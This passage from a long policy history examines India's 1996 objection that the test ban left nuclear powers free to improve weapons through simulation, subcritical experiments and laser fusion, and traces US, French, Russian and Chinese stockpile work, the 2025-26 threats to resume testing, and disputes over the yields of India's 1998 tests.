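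Ghose gave the most precise version of the argument on 20 August. She said that subcritical testing, advanced computer simulation and weapon-related uses of laser ignition would together lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons even without explosions. According to Mistry, who quotes the statement, she specified that the simulation would use "extensive data relating to previous explosive testing". This detail makes her objection depend on past tests rather than on modern laboratories, which any rich country could build.

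### The argument in five steps

Put together, India's statements amount to this argument:

1. The nuclear-weapon states have data from their past test explosions.
2. With those data, they can use simulation, subcritical experiments and laser fusion to design better weapons.
3. The treaty leaves these substitute methods legal.
4. A state without such data cannot get as much out of the same methods.
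5. So the gap between the nuclear-weapon states and the others will last or grow.

The conclusion applies to both a frozen gap and a widening one, but the gap can widen only if the leaders keep improving. Ghose's claim about a fourth generation meant that the gap would widen, and the American reply mainly addressed that point.

Nobody seriously disputed that old test data were valuable. France insisted on its last six tests partly to calibrate its computer simulations. According to the Acronym Institute, France later said those tests had allowed it to drop its demand for a threshold. Russia also wanted to analyse data from its past tests and build codes that could simulate a thermonuclear explosion.

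### Whether old data can yield new weapons

John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the American position in Geneva on 23 January 1996, two days before Ghose's speech. In November, the United States had lost much of the goodwill from its zero-yield decision when the Energy Department announced that it would begin subcritical experiments in Nevada the following June. Holum (1996), in *Statement to the United States Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament*, said he brought a new message from President Clinton. The Acronym Institute reprints the passage on what the ban would prevent.

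Holum said that without tests, the nuclear-weapon states could not "pursue confidently" several new kinds of weapon. These included an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, a "nuclear shotgun", weapons with enhanced radiation, microwaves or electromagnetic pulses, and "mini-nukes" and "micro-nukes" designed to use very small nuclear explosions. In another passage, which Mistry quotes, he said that safely maintaining existing designs was "a far cry" from developing new ones with confidence.

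This is a good answer to the claim about a fourth generation. A simulation predicts what should happen if its users' physics is right, and past explosions can confirm that physics only for the conditions they produced. A weapon based on a new principle operates outside those conditions. The National Research Council reached much the same view years later.

Holum's answer is weaker against India's other objection, raised since 1995, that the nuclear powers would keep "refining existing" weapons. He listed exotic weapons that the ban would stop, but that does not address improvements to existing ones. Many modifications fall between maintaining an old warhead and inventing a new type, and officials described this work vaguely. The Acronym Institute points out that "safety and reliability" could mean preventing accidents, but could also cover making the fission trigger more efficient or changing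 a warhead's yield-to-weight ratio.

Laser fusion was also in dispute. Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, feared that these experiments could produce data useful for new types of weapon. His warning supports Ghose's reasoning, but a military would need much more than useful data before it trusted a new weapon.

Almost everyone who spoke on this question had a reason to exaggerate. Weapons laboratories tend to talk up what they can do in order to win funding, as the Acronym Institute notes, and governments that sign arms control treaties tend to reassure their military that little will change. Holum, addressing foreign delegations, had the opposite incentive, to stress how much the treaty would hurt. India wanted to keep its own nuclear option open, so it had a reason to make the substitutes for testing sound powerful. The claims made at the time are therefore weaker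 evidence than the later record of what the laboratories achieved, which the next part of the history provides.

### Whether anyone could have verified a laboratory ban

No government denied that the treaty left the substitute methods legal. The treaty's defenders usually argued that nobody could enforce a ban on them. Seismic stations can detect explosions but not calculations. Mistry adds that a state could continue banned experiments undetected.

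If that is right, a wider ban might not have helped India. It would have bound governments that kept their word or could not hide violations, and left others free to cheat. India worried most about China and Pakistan, which both ran their weapons programmes in secret.

By March 1996 India had moved away from its 1993 call for a verifiable treaty and held that the technical limits of verification should not stop negotiators from banning improvements to weapons. Mistry reports that the shift was also practical, because Indian negotiators felt the talks had lost the balance between scope and verification and, with a small team, chose to concentrate on scope.

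The verification objection is weaker than it looks, though, because the negotiators had already accepted a zero-yield limit that outsiders could not fully check. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked in Clinton's White House science office, argued against the American subcritical experiments. He said that a subcritical experiment at the test site would look virtually the same from space as a hydronuclear experiment, which the treaty bans. Seismic data could not show how much of the energy was nuclear.

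Underground experiments are still easier to detect than simulations, because an experiment needs a shaft, a crew and a site that satellites can watch, while a simulation can run in any building with enough computers. But the difficulty of verification can't be the whole reason the nuclear powers refused to limit laboratory work, because the United States had promised that work to its own weapons establishment.

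Iran wanted the five nuclear powers to close their test sites and destroy the equipment there. Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed the idea. This would have been easier to check, because satellites and visitors could have confirmed that a site was shut. The United States refused on behalf of the five, saying that the sites were also research laboratories. Closing them would have ended the planned experiments under the Nevada desert but would not have affected lasers or computers elsewhere. The supporters never put forward a treaty text, which made the idea easy to drop.

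Some weapons experts also doubted that the nuclear powers needed all the methods they were keeping. Richard Garwin, a former American weapon designer, said in 1993 that the United States could maintain identical copies of its weapons for many decades by sampling, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture. Sergei Kortunov of the Russian foreign ministry said much the same about Russia's weapons. Other American scientists agreed, provided the United States stopped modifying its designs. Such a programme would not have needed subcritical experiments or a giant fusion laser.

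Their testimony supports both sides of the argument. It suggests that the United States kept more legal methods than maintenance required, as India suspected. It also shows that experts didn't think the old data would inevitably be used to improve weapons. A nuclear power could have chosen only to maintain the weapons it had.

### Whether newcomers could use the same methods

India had good reason to say that a state with one old test would learn less from laboratory work than a state with a thousand. Mistry, who is generally sceptical of India's position, agrees that the ban restricts states less if they have test data and other ways of experimenting. The best example is France, which had carried out 204 tests before its final series and still wanted six more before it relied on simulation. India had only its 1974 test, and a simulation calibrated against a single explosion is unreliable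 for explosions that differ much from it.

Wealth mattered as well as test data. Russia had inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests, but it lacked money and machines, and its officials feared that they could not afford to keep up if the American programme pushed weapons research forward. Part of the gap that India attributed to history was therefore a gap in wealth, which existed before the treaty and would have existed without it.

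A state with few tests of its own could also get help from others. The United States reportedly offered to share some data and expertise with Britain and France, and potentially with Russia and China, to win over reluctant weapons institutions. Jasjit Singh, an Indian strategic analyst quoted by Outlook India, said the treaty set the stage for a new arms race in quality, and pointed to American technical help for France as one sign of it. These offers did not help India because they went to states already among the five recognised nuclear powers.

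Egypt and Iran worried about an assessment by some independent scientists that Israel could already carry out hydronuclear tests in a laboratory. If the scientists were right, a state with no confirmed test could gain from small experiments. That would not overturn India's claim, because Israel may have had outside help or conducted an undeclared test, but it suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states were not the only ones able to use substitute methods.

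The Acronym Institute also warned the United States that other countries would copy its example, and that advancing technology would narrow gaps in expertise sooner than people expected. On that view, the substitutes for testing would favour the leaders at first and then spread. India's argument holds only if the leaders' advantage lasts, and in 1996 nobody could show that it would.

### Why an equal rule can have unequal costs

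Even if the gap never grew, India could complain that it would lose more under the ban. A state that has tested once can learn much more from its next explosion than a state that has tested a thousand times, at least about designs the more experienced state already understands.

If a state's knowledge grows with the logarithm of the number of its tests, so that each doubling of that number adds the same amount, then a second test adds about 700 times as much knowledge as the 1,031st, which would have been the next American test. The true curve is unknown, but China exploded a thermonuclear device on its sixth test, which suggests that early tests can teach a great deal.

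If the JASON report and Garwin were right that small explosions were of marginal use for safety and that identical weapons could last for decades without testing, the United States gave up little by stopping. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the test ban committee in 1994, said in early 1995 that technologically advanced nations reach a point where they can do without a weapon or an activity, and then move to ban it for everyone else.

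The American military still acted as if testing was useful, though. It wanted to keep explosions of 500 tons, and it gave way only in return for a costly programme. This makes more sense if the returns from testing diminish only within a familiar family of designs. American designers working on a nuclear-explosion-pumped laser would have been near the start again, learning a lot from each test. The ban did little to hinder the United States in keeping its existing arsenal, but considerably more to hinder it in inventing new weapons. India had tested neither a boosted weapon nor a thermonuclear one, so it still had almost everything beyond a simple fission bomb to learn.

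India's position was partly the result of its own choices. No treaty it had joined prevented it from testing underground between 1974 and 1996, and France and China both used the last months before the signing to finish their programmes. India held back for 22 years, and the ban would have turned that restraint into a permanent disadvantage. Indians understandably found this galling, but it is less clear that it made the treaty unfair, because the benefits were unequal too. India stood to gain more from a ban that stopped China from testing further and Pakistan from testing at all than a country with no nuclear neighbours did.

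### Who agreed with India, and the compromise in the preamble

Other countries also raised the technical objection, at least one of them before India. Indonesia argued in 1994 that the treaty should cover "testing through super-computer simulation". In 1995 it formally proposed a ban on all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not, but it withdrew the idea in February 1996. The same month, Iran presented a complete draft treaty that restored a prohibition on nuclear weapon tests. When the United States announced its subcritical experiments, Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised them in the conference.

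On 20 June, in the session where India refused to sign, Iran's ambassador, Sirous Nasseri, said that a treaty was not comprehensive if it let the nuclear powers develop their systems through simulation and subcritical tests. But he said Iran might consider the narrower scope if the preamble at least committed members to end the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons and to disarm within a fixed period.

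Pakistan came closer to accepting the treaty. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, wanted a broader scope but thought the existing text would help to constrain both new types of weapon and improvements to old ones, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). He and Ghose were considering the same loophole, but he compared the treaty with continued testing, while Ghose compared it with a treaty that would have ended weapons development altogether.

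Ramaker and several leading non-aligned states chose to compromise in the preamble. A statement of purpose there would avoid the disputes about verification and compliance that a ban on improving weapons would have raised in the main articles. Ramaker's draft of 28 May described a halt to nuclear explosions as an effective disarmament measure because it would stop states from creating advanced new kinds of weapon and would have the effect of "constraining" how they developed and improved nuclear weapons in general.

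The claim in this wording is Holum's, that stopping explosions will hold back the improvement of nuclear weapons. It sounds like a concession to India, but it prohibits nothing beyond the explosions. In late June, thirteen non-aligned states had unsuccessfully proposed a preamble calling for a treaty that "should end" development and improvement, but the final text kept the weaker verb, "constraining".

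The Acronym Institute found that, of the language India had proposed in January, the conference accepted only a requirement that review conferences also examine whether members were achieving the aims of the preamble. A government could use that provision to question the work of the weapons laboratories. The first review conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force. The treaty is not yet in force, so no government has been able to use the provision.

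## What the nuclear powers did without test explosions, 1996 to 2026

None of the five nuclear-weapon states has acknowledged a nuclear explosion since China's test of July 1996. India had predicted that they would keep improving their weapons anyway, and would eventually use old test data and laboratory work to develop a fourth generation of them. The United States is the best case for checking this prediction because it had the longest test record, has spent heavily on substitutes for testing, and publishes far more about the results than Russia or China.

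### How stockpile stewardship works

The United States stopped testing in September 1992 and began its stockpile stewardship programme in 1995. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, runs the programme, mostly through the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The laboratories start with warheads whose designs worked in past tests. As parts age and factories close, the laboratories have to judge whether a repaired or altered warhead would still work.

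Designers run a computer model of an old explosion and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. While testing was legal, they could adjust the model until it fitted and fire another test if the design changed. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer interviewed in *Answers from underground* (Gibson 2025), called testing "the world's biggest shortcut" because nobody had to understand every detail of the weapon. But a model adjusted to fit one explosion may match it for the wrong reasons, and can then give wrong results when a part changes. The laboratories therefore try to replace the adjustments with measured physics.

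Some of the measurements come from hydrodynamic tests, in which a metal standing in for the plutonium flows like a liquid under pressure. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes how the laboratories combine such experiments with historical test data to check the codes they use to certify weapons.

Plutonium behaves differently from other metals, so the laboratories also need subcritical experiments, which they run nearly 300 metres under the Nevada desert. Chemical explosives implode plutonium inside a steel vessel. Since 2003, a pair of X-ray sources called Cygnus has taken images that show how fast the metal moves, how dense it becomes and whether it collapses evenly. Workers then permanently seal the vessel in a tunnel. The NNSA carried out its 34th subcritical experiment on 14 May 2024 (Kimball, 2024, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical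 Nuclear Experiment*), and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned a series of five more from early 2026.

These experiments still leave out part of what a test would show. A subcritical implosion has to stop short of a chain reaction, and Cygnus gives a poor view of its last moments. Two new machines should help. ZEUS will fire a burst of neutrons into the collapsing plutonium and measure the gamma rays that come out, which show how close the metal came to a chain reaction. Scorpius, a 120-metre accelerator, will take four images late in the implosion, but Gibson gives its expected start as the early 2030s. By then, the laboratories will have gone nearly forty years since the test ban treaty without such images of plutonium.

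Scientists use laser fusion to study a later stage of the explosion, when fusion fuel burns. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of heavy hydrogen until the hydrogen fuses. On 7 April 2025 one shot released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The previous record was 5.2 megajoules.

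The improvement shows how simulation and experiment inform each other. In models, the sharp edges of a tungsten layer in the capsule's shell appeared to make shell material mix into the fuel and spoil the burn, so Livermore's scientists made the amount of tungsten rise and fall gradually. Two shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old one, according to the Russian-language article *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

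An energy of 8.6 megajoules equals about two kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the 1.8 kilograms the United States wanted to keep legal in 1994 and then gave up. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes plans for shots above 30 megajoules once an upgraded laser starts work in 2032, and for a later facility producing over 200 megajoules, or about 48 kilograms of TNT. Britain's opening bid in 1994 was 45 kilograms. These comparisons cover only energy, because designers learn about burning fusion fuel from a fuel pellet, whereas the small explosions that negotiators argued about would have shown them how a real plutonium core behaves.

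All these measurements go into the simulations. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer reached 1.742 exaflops (quintillion calculations a second) in 2024, and its uses include work on two warheads in development, the W87-1 and W93 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). HPE, its manufacturer, now lists it at 1.809 exaflops and ranks it second in the world (*Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). That is about 1.8 million times the trillion calculations a second that an American weapons computer first reached in the winter after the treaty opened for signature.

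### Deciding that a warhead will work

The laboratories express their confidence in a warhead as a margin divided by an uncertainty. If the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon is expected to release 10 units of energy and the second stage needs at least 7 to ignite, the margin is 3. With a combined uncertainty of 1, the ratio is 3, which is comfortable. If ageing cuts the output to 8.5 and a replacement material raises the uncertainty to 1.5, the ratio falls to 1, and nobody can promise that the weapon will work.

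Better experiments reduce the uncertainty. Engineers can also raise the margin, for example by supplying more or fresher tritium, the radioactive hydrogen that boosts the first stage. The United States produced 223 grams of tritium in 2007 and 3,300 grams in 2025, according to *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), by the head of the NNSA. The more a design differs from weapons that have been exploded in tests, the harder it is to estimate the uncertainty, so designers stay close to those weapons.

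The United States certifies a warhead before it enters the stockpile. After that, the heads of the three laboratories assess each type every year, and the head of US Strategic Command gives a separate opinion. Their reports go to the president through the energy and defence secretaries and cover whether any problem requires a nuclear test. According to GAO, the US testing moratorium is based on a continuing assessment that the country does not need tests to keep its weapons safe and effective.

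The American method of maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions is expensive. For 2027 the NNSA has asked Congress for $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work. About a sixth of that, $4.6 billion, would pay for research and experiments. Williams gives $1.5 billion for the work that includes subcritical experiments, $914 million for laser fusion and $910 million for computing. Most of the rest of the request would go to producing, maintaining and moving weapons and rebuilding factories. The research budget alone is far more than most states could spend, so money as well as test data limits who can copy the American method.

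### What changed in the American arsenal

The United States has used these methods to keep old warheads and to give several of them new military uses. The table lists the main changes. Dates for unfinished work come from Williams, and information on the origins of the explosives comes from official descriptions and outside analysts.

| Warhead | What changed | Origin of the nuclear explosive | Status |
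|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 | Hard case for penetrating the ground | B61-7 bomb | In service since 1997 |
| W76-1 | Renewed parts and a better fuze | Original W76 | Production finished in 2018 |
| W76-2 | Much lower yield | Altered W76-1 | Deployed in late 2019 |
| B61-12 | Guided tail, replacing several older bombs | B61-4 bomb | Production finished |
| B61-13 | Guided tail with a higher yield | B61-7 bomb | In production since May 2025 |
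| W88 Alt 370 | New firing system and fresh chemical explosives | Unchanged W88 nuclear parts | Production finished in December 2025 |
| W80-4 | Adapted to a new cruise missile | W80-1 | First complete warhead due in 2027 |
| W87-1 | Newly made plutonium cores | Based on the W87-0 | First warhead due in the early 2030s |
| W93 | New warhead for submarine missiles | Based on tested designs | Production due from the mid-2030s |

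In 1997, the Acronym Institute reported that critics cited the B61-11 bomb as a significant improvement made without testing. Engineers had put an existing explosive in a stronger case so that the bomb could bury itself before going off. This gave military planners a weapon against underground targets without changing the physics of the explosion.

The B61-12 shows how much a state can improve a nuclear bomb without changing its explosive. Analysts commonly rate a weapon's effectiveness against a hardened target by dividing its yield, raised to the two-thirds power, by the square of its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Public estimates put the B61-12's maximum yield at 50 kilotons and the older B61-7's at 360, about seven times as much. If the B61-12's guided tail roughly halves the miss distance, it can be about as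 effective against hardened targets as the B61-7.

The W76-1 warhead was similarly improved. Its new fuze can adjust the height of the explosion to compensate when the warhead is about to overshoot. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol, three American specialists, estimated in 2017 that this roughly tripled the ability of the American missile force to destroy hardened targets. None of these upgrades needed a nuclear test, and most of the work didn't need data from old tests. A state that had conducted few tests could also fit better guidance and fuzes to its warheads, so these upgrades are weaker evidence for India's argument than their military value suggests.

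Old test data mattered more for the W76-2, an existing warhead that the United States modified to have a much lower yield. Outside analysts think the laboratories disabled the second stage so that only the first, the fission stage, explodes, with a yield of perhaps five to eight kilotons instead of about ninety. The United States could make this change with confidence because it already knew from past tests how the first stage behaves.

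The NNSA wanted the B61-13 to have more power against certain harder and larger targets, so it based the bomb on the B61-7 instead of designing a bigger explosive. The United States had many designs to choose from after about a thousand tests, while India had conducted only one test by 1996.

### Replacement designs and new ones

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the most serious attempt after 1996 to go beyond refurbishing existing warheads. From 2005, Congress funded studies of a warhead with wide margins that would be easier to make and maintain, and that the laboratories could certify without a test. In 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's proposal over a more novel one from Los Alamos. An important reason was that Livermore's design started from a first stage the laboratory had tested in the 1980s but never put into service.

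JASON, the group of scientists whose advice had helped bring about the zero-yield test ban, reviewed the plan and found that certification without testing was not yet assured. Congress withheld money for 2008, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009. The episode suggests that old tests made a replacement design possible, but that the laboratories' confidence alone was not enough to get it built. It also mattered that many members of Congress doubted the country needed a new warhead.

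The W93 is the closest thing to a successor. Officials have said since 2020 that its main nuclear components will be based on designs that the United States has in service or has tested, and that it will not need a nuclear test. It is a new warhead, not just a life extension of an old one, but if officials have described it correctly, its nuclear explosive does not rely on a new principle. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how far the complete assembly differs from devices exploded before 1992.

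The laboratories now do much more than maintain existing warheads. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* covers seven concurrent warhead modernisation programmes and the W93's move into full engineering development. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) puts W93 funding at $1.1 billion for the year, up from $807 million. The department's justification also lists designing nuclear explosives among the uses of its subcritical testing equipment, which is close to what India suspected in 1996.

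Williams went further in April 2026, telling Congress that the NNSA was designing "novel and advanced capabilities", including better ways to attack deeply buried targets, and would no longer see itself only as a scientific stewardship organisation. He wants to demonstrate new systems within two years and deliver them within another two. The request includes $499 million for this. None of these systems has yet entered service, and "novel" may well refer to a new casing or delivery method for a familiar explosive. If the NNSA tries to certify an unfamiliar explosive, it will face the limit Holum described in 1996.

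### What the National Academies found

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under a test ban if it paid for the necessary work. In 2009 JASON concluded that methods already in use could extend the lives of the warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. In 2012 the National Research Council repeated the Academy's conclusion and found that the technical tools had turned out better than expected in 2002.

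The 2012 committee also asked what would happen if other states developed weapons while the United States kept to the ban. It found that states at various levels of capability could develop less capable weapons with or without the treaty. The United States would not need to resume testing in response, it concluded, because it already had weapons at least as capable or could produce them using what it had learned from past tests.

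American supporters of the test ban cite this finding as evidence that the treaty is safe. It also supports India's argument, because it means that a country's past explosions still give it choices that other countries lack. That advantage shrinks outside the range of what a state has tested, where the committee thought even Russia and China would need new explosions.

The conclusion depends on continued spending on scientists and equipment, even for a state that already has test data. Much of the experimental equipment is ageing, and the NNSA warned in 2022 that without early investment it might lack a capability it needed between 2035 and 2040. It has since planned for buildings, but GAO found that it had not fully assessed the cost of the scientists and equipment to put in them. At the National Ignition Facility, delayed maintenance damaged the optics, and the operators temporarily cut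 the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules.

### France, Russia and China

France is the clearest case outside the United States. It spent 10 billion francs on a programme to prepare for the end of testing, and by 1997 it was building a laser fusion facility near Bordeaux and an X-ray machine for hydrodynamic tests, according to the Acronym Institute. The laser began operating in 2014. France also built two warheads based on the "robust" concept from its last test series, one for aircraft from 2009 and one for submarine missiles from about 2016.

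These warheads were new, and France certified them by simulation without exploding the finished designs. That fits India's prediction better than the American record does. But the designers had planned for a test ban and had tested the underlying concept by explosion, so France too was working close to what it had tested. France dismantled its Pacific test site in the meantime, which suggests it expected the method to last.

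There is much less public evidence about Russia. After Russia accepted a zero-yield ban, its atomic energy ministry obtained American supercomputer technology for its two weapons laboratories, even though Washington tried to back out of the deal. Russia has also conducted subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. By most accounts, it rebuilds its warheads more often than the United States does and relies less on understanding how old ones age. This is closer to the cheaper method that Garwin and Kortunov recommended in the 1990s, although it requires keeping factories running.

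Russia has also developed new delivery systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a long-range nuclear torpedo. A new delivery system is not evidence of a new nuclear explosive, and outsiders do not know what warheads Russia intends for these weapons.

China is harder still to judge. Satellite images published in early 2025 showed a large laser fusion centre under construction at Mianyang, with a layout like Livermore's and a target hall that one outside estimate put at about 50% larger. China, which has conducted 45 tests, is therefore investing in the substitutes for testing that India expected to favour states with many more. The building shows what China wants to learn, but we can't tell from it what China has achieved with its warheads.

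### The missing fourth generation

Specialists usually count fission bombs as the first generation of nuclear weapons and thermonuclear ones as the second. The third covers weapons that direct or change the effects of an explosion, such as the X-ray laser on Holum's list. A fourth-generation weapon would release nuclear energy in a new way, for example by igniting fusion fuel without a fission bomb. Ghose predicted this fourth generation in 1996.

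There is no public sign of a weapon built on a new principle. The National Ignition Facility ignited fusion fuel without a fission bomb for the first time in December 2022, so the science Ghose worried about has advanced. But the facility is the size of three American football fields and releases as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, while a warhead has to fit on a missile. A country, especially Russia or China, could hide a design study, but deploying such a weapon without ever exploding it would require more trust in simulation than even the laboratories claim to have.

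The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a statement by several campaigning groups, credits the ban with impeding new and more advanced warhead designs. No fourth-generation weapon and no known new third-generation weapon has appeared in thirty years. That is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because the leading states also lost interest in many exotic projects when the Cold War ended. Still, Holum's forecast about new kinds of weapon has held up better than Ghose's, while India's warning that the nuclear powers would refine existing ones has largely come true.

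### The opposite complaint in the US Senate

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Ratification required a two-thirds majority. Many opponents argued that the treaty would hurt the United States, the leading state, and their reasons were nearly the reverse of India's.

Opponents of the test ban said that stewardship was unproven. Six former defence secretaries wrote to the Senate that it would not be mature for at least ten years and could not replace testing, so confidence in the stockpile would decline over the coming decades. Opponents also argued that the United States had more to lose from unreliable weapons than most states, since its allies relied on them for protection. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, added that the country would be at a disadvantage if it kept strictly to zero yield while others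 ran explosions too small to detect.

The treaty's defenders answered that the United States had already stopped testing and had little wish to start again, so the treaty would mainly bind other countries. They also had Clinton's assurance that he could withdraw if an important warhead failed certification. But the laboratory directors could not promise senators that stewardship would succeed, and part of the programme was still being built. Cautious senators had reason to hesitate, although the vote also followed a bitter party dispute, and supporters had too little time to find more votes.

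The sceptics were right about the delays. The National Ignition Facility missed its 2012 target for ignition by ten years, and the United States still cannot make plutonium cores at the rate it wants. Nuclear explosions would also have taught designers things they still cannot learn in the laboratory.

Their main fear has not come true so far. The yearly assessments have not led any president to order a test, and the reviews of 2009 and 2012 found the existing weapons in good order. The laboratories that run stewardship also write the assessments, so they have an interest in its success. But they would also have an interest in renewed testing, and the outside reviews reached similar conclusions.

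India's complaint and the senators' complaint can both be partly right, because the senators worried about keeping and extending the American lead, while India worried about never catching up. A state satisfied with its existing arsenal can more easily accept the kind of loss the senators feared.

### Threats to test again, 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other states. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways. Some people took the order to mean missile tests. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. President Putin then told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations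 to test.

The American position hardened in February 2026, when Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the United States would return to nuclear testing at the low yields it accused China and Russia of using, without giant explosions in the atmosphere. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports his main evidence, a magnitude 2.75 tremor that instruments in Kazakhstan recorded on 22 June 2020. Yeaw attributed it to an explosion in a large underground cavity near China's old test site.

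China called the accusation "outright lies", and Russia also denies testing. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity at the site in satellite images. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation in Vienna, said that his monitors had detected nothing like a nuclear weapon test, but that they could only observe explosions of 500 tons or more, so they could have missed a smaller one.

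A common formula for explosions in hard rock sets the magnitude at 4.45 plus 0.75 times the logarithm of the yield in kilotons. Extrapolated down to magnitude 2.75, it gives a yield of about five tons. A large cavity can muffle the signal by a factor of up to about seventy, however, which would allow an explosion of nearly 400 tons. These figures are rough and assume that there was an explosion at all. Designers would learn fairly little about a boosted weapon from a five-ton explosion, but 400 tons is well above what Cochran and Paine considered enough for useful work on new boosted designs.

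In March 2026 Yeaw's superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators there was still no decision on what a testing programme would look like. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) quotes him saying that the alleged foreign tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Robinson had raised much the same concern in 1999. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) notes that the budget request published in April had no separate line for nuclear testing.

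By September the administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive testing that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), though the association's director believed the White House was still exploring its options. On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connected the experiment with the kind of muffled testing China allegedly conducts.

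If the accusation against China is true, China apparently still considered explosions worth the political risk, even though it had lasers, computers and the results of 45 tests. That would support India's claim that substitutes work less well for states with little test data. The accusation against Russia supports this claim less, since Russia has the results of 715 tests, although it has had less money for laboratories. If neither state tested, the accusations are evidence only of what American officials fear.

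Yeaw and DiNanno justified the American threats by what rivals might be gaining and cited no defect in an American warhead, so the threats are not good evidence that stewardship has failed. Their argument implies that even an experienced state can learn something useful from small explosions. That is hard to reconcile with JASON's 1995 advice that such explosions would do little for the safety of the American stockpile. Both could be true if the aim is now to design new weapons rather than maintain old ones, as Williams's plans suggest.

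Some of the strongest American arguments against resuming tests resemble India's 1996 argument against the test ban. The specialists interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and catch up in nuclear knowledge. On that view, the moratorium protects a lead that the United States built with about a thousand test explosions.

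## How India, Pakistan and China fared after 1996

India refused the test ban partly to keep its freedom to test. It tested in May 1998 and has not set off a nuclear explosion since. Pakistan also stayed outside the treaty and tested in the same month. China signed, although it had carried out only 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States. If the ban froze the gap between leading and lagging states, these three countries should show the effect, though other factors complicate each case.

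### The tests of May 1998

Mistry cites press reports that Indian weapons scientists asked the United Front government in 1997 for permission to test. Prime Minister H. D. Deve Gowda refused, and later said he had been worried about the economy. The BJP took office in March 1998 with a programme that included inducting nuclear weapons, and a small group of its leaders authorised the tests within weeks.

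On 11 May 1998 India simultaneously exploded three devices at Pokhran, the desert site it had used in 1974. India's atomic energy department and defence research organisation (DAE and DRDO 1998) announced yields of about 12 kilotons for a fission device and 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear one. The third device released less than a kiloton, as did each of the two India exploded on 13 May. The scientists said they had kept the thermonuclear yield low to contain the explosion and avoid damaging houses in nearby villages.

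R. Chidambaram, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, later described the thermonuclear device as a 45-kiloton, two-stage weapon with a boosted first stage and all the features needed for delivery by missile or aircraft. If it worked, India had gone from one simple fission explosion to the most advanced class of weapon in a single series of tests. China, which moved unusually fast, had needed six tests to reach that class.

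### Whether the thermonuclear device worked

Seismologists outside India soon doubted the announced yields. Frontline reported that Terry Wallace, a geophysicist at the University of Arizona, used records from around the world to estimate the total for 11 May at 10 to 15 kilotons, against an Indian claim of about 60. India claimed 800 tons for the explosions of 13 May, but no station outside the country detected them, so Wallace put them at no more than 100 to 150 tons. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* reported that American officials had also been suspicious from the start.

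A second group tried to avoid the uncertainties of local geology by comparing India's explosions of 11 May 1998 with its 1974 test. Douglas (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, used twelve stations that had recorded both. The comparison implied that the 1998 total was at most about three times the 1974 yield. If the 1974 test released 13 kilotons, the limit for 1998 is about 40 kilotons. One Indian estimate for 1974 is 8 kilotons, which would lower the limit to about 25. A separate calculation from surface waves gave 15 to 20 kilotons, and Douglas concluded that the true figure was closer to 20 than to 60.

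If the total was 20 kilotons and the fission device produced its announced 12, the thermonuclear device produced about 8, which its first stage might have released on its own. The trade journal *Nucleonics Week* reported in November 1998 that analysts at Livermore had concluded that the second stage failed to ignite as planned. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) collects this and other evidence of a failure.

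Indian scientists replied that waves from the two larger explosions had partly cancelled each other out, and that foreign seismologists had misjudged the rock at Pokhran. Douglas found the assumption about cancellation unjustified. The argument about rock is also weak, because the 1974 test was also at Pokhran and gives a local comparison.

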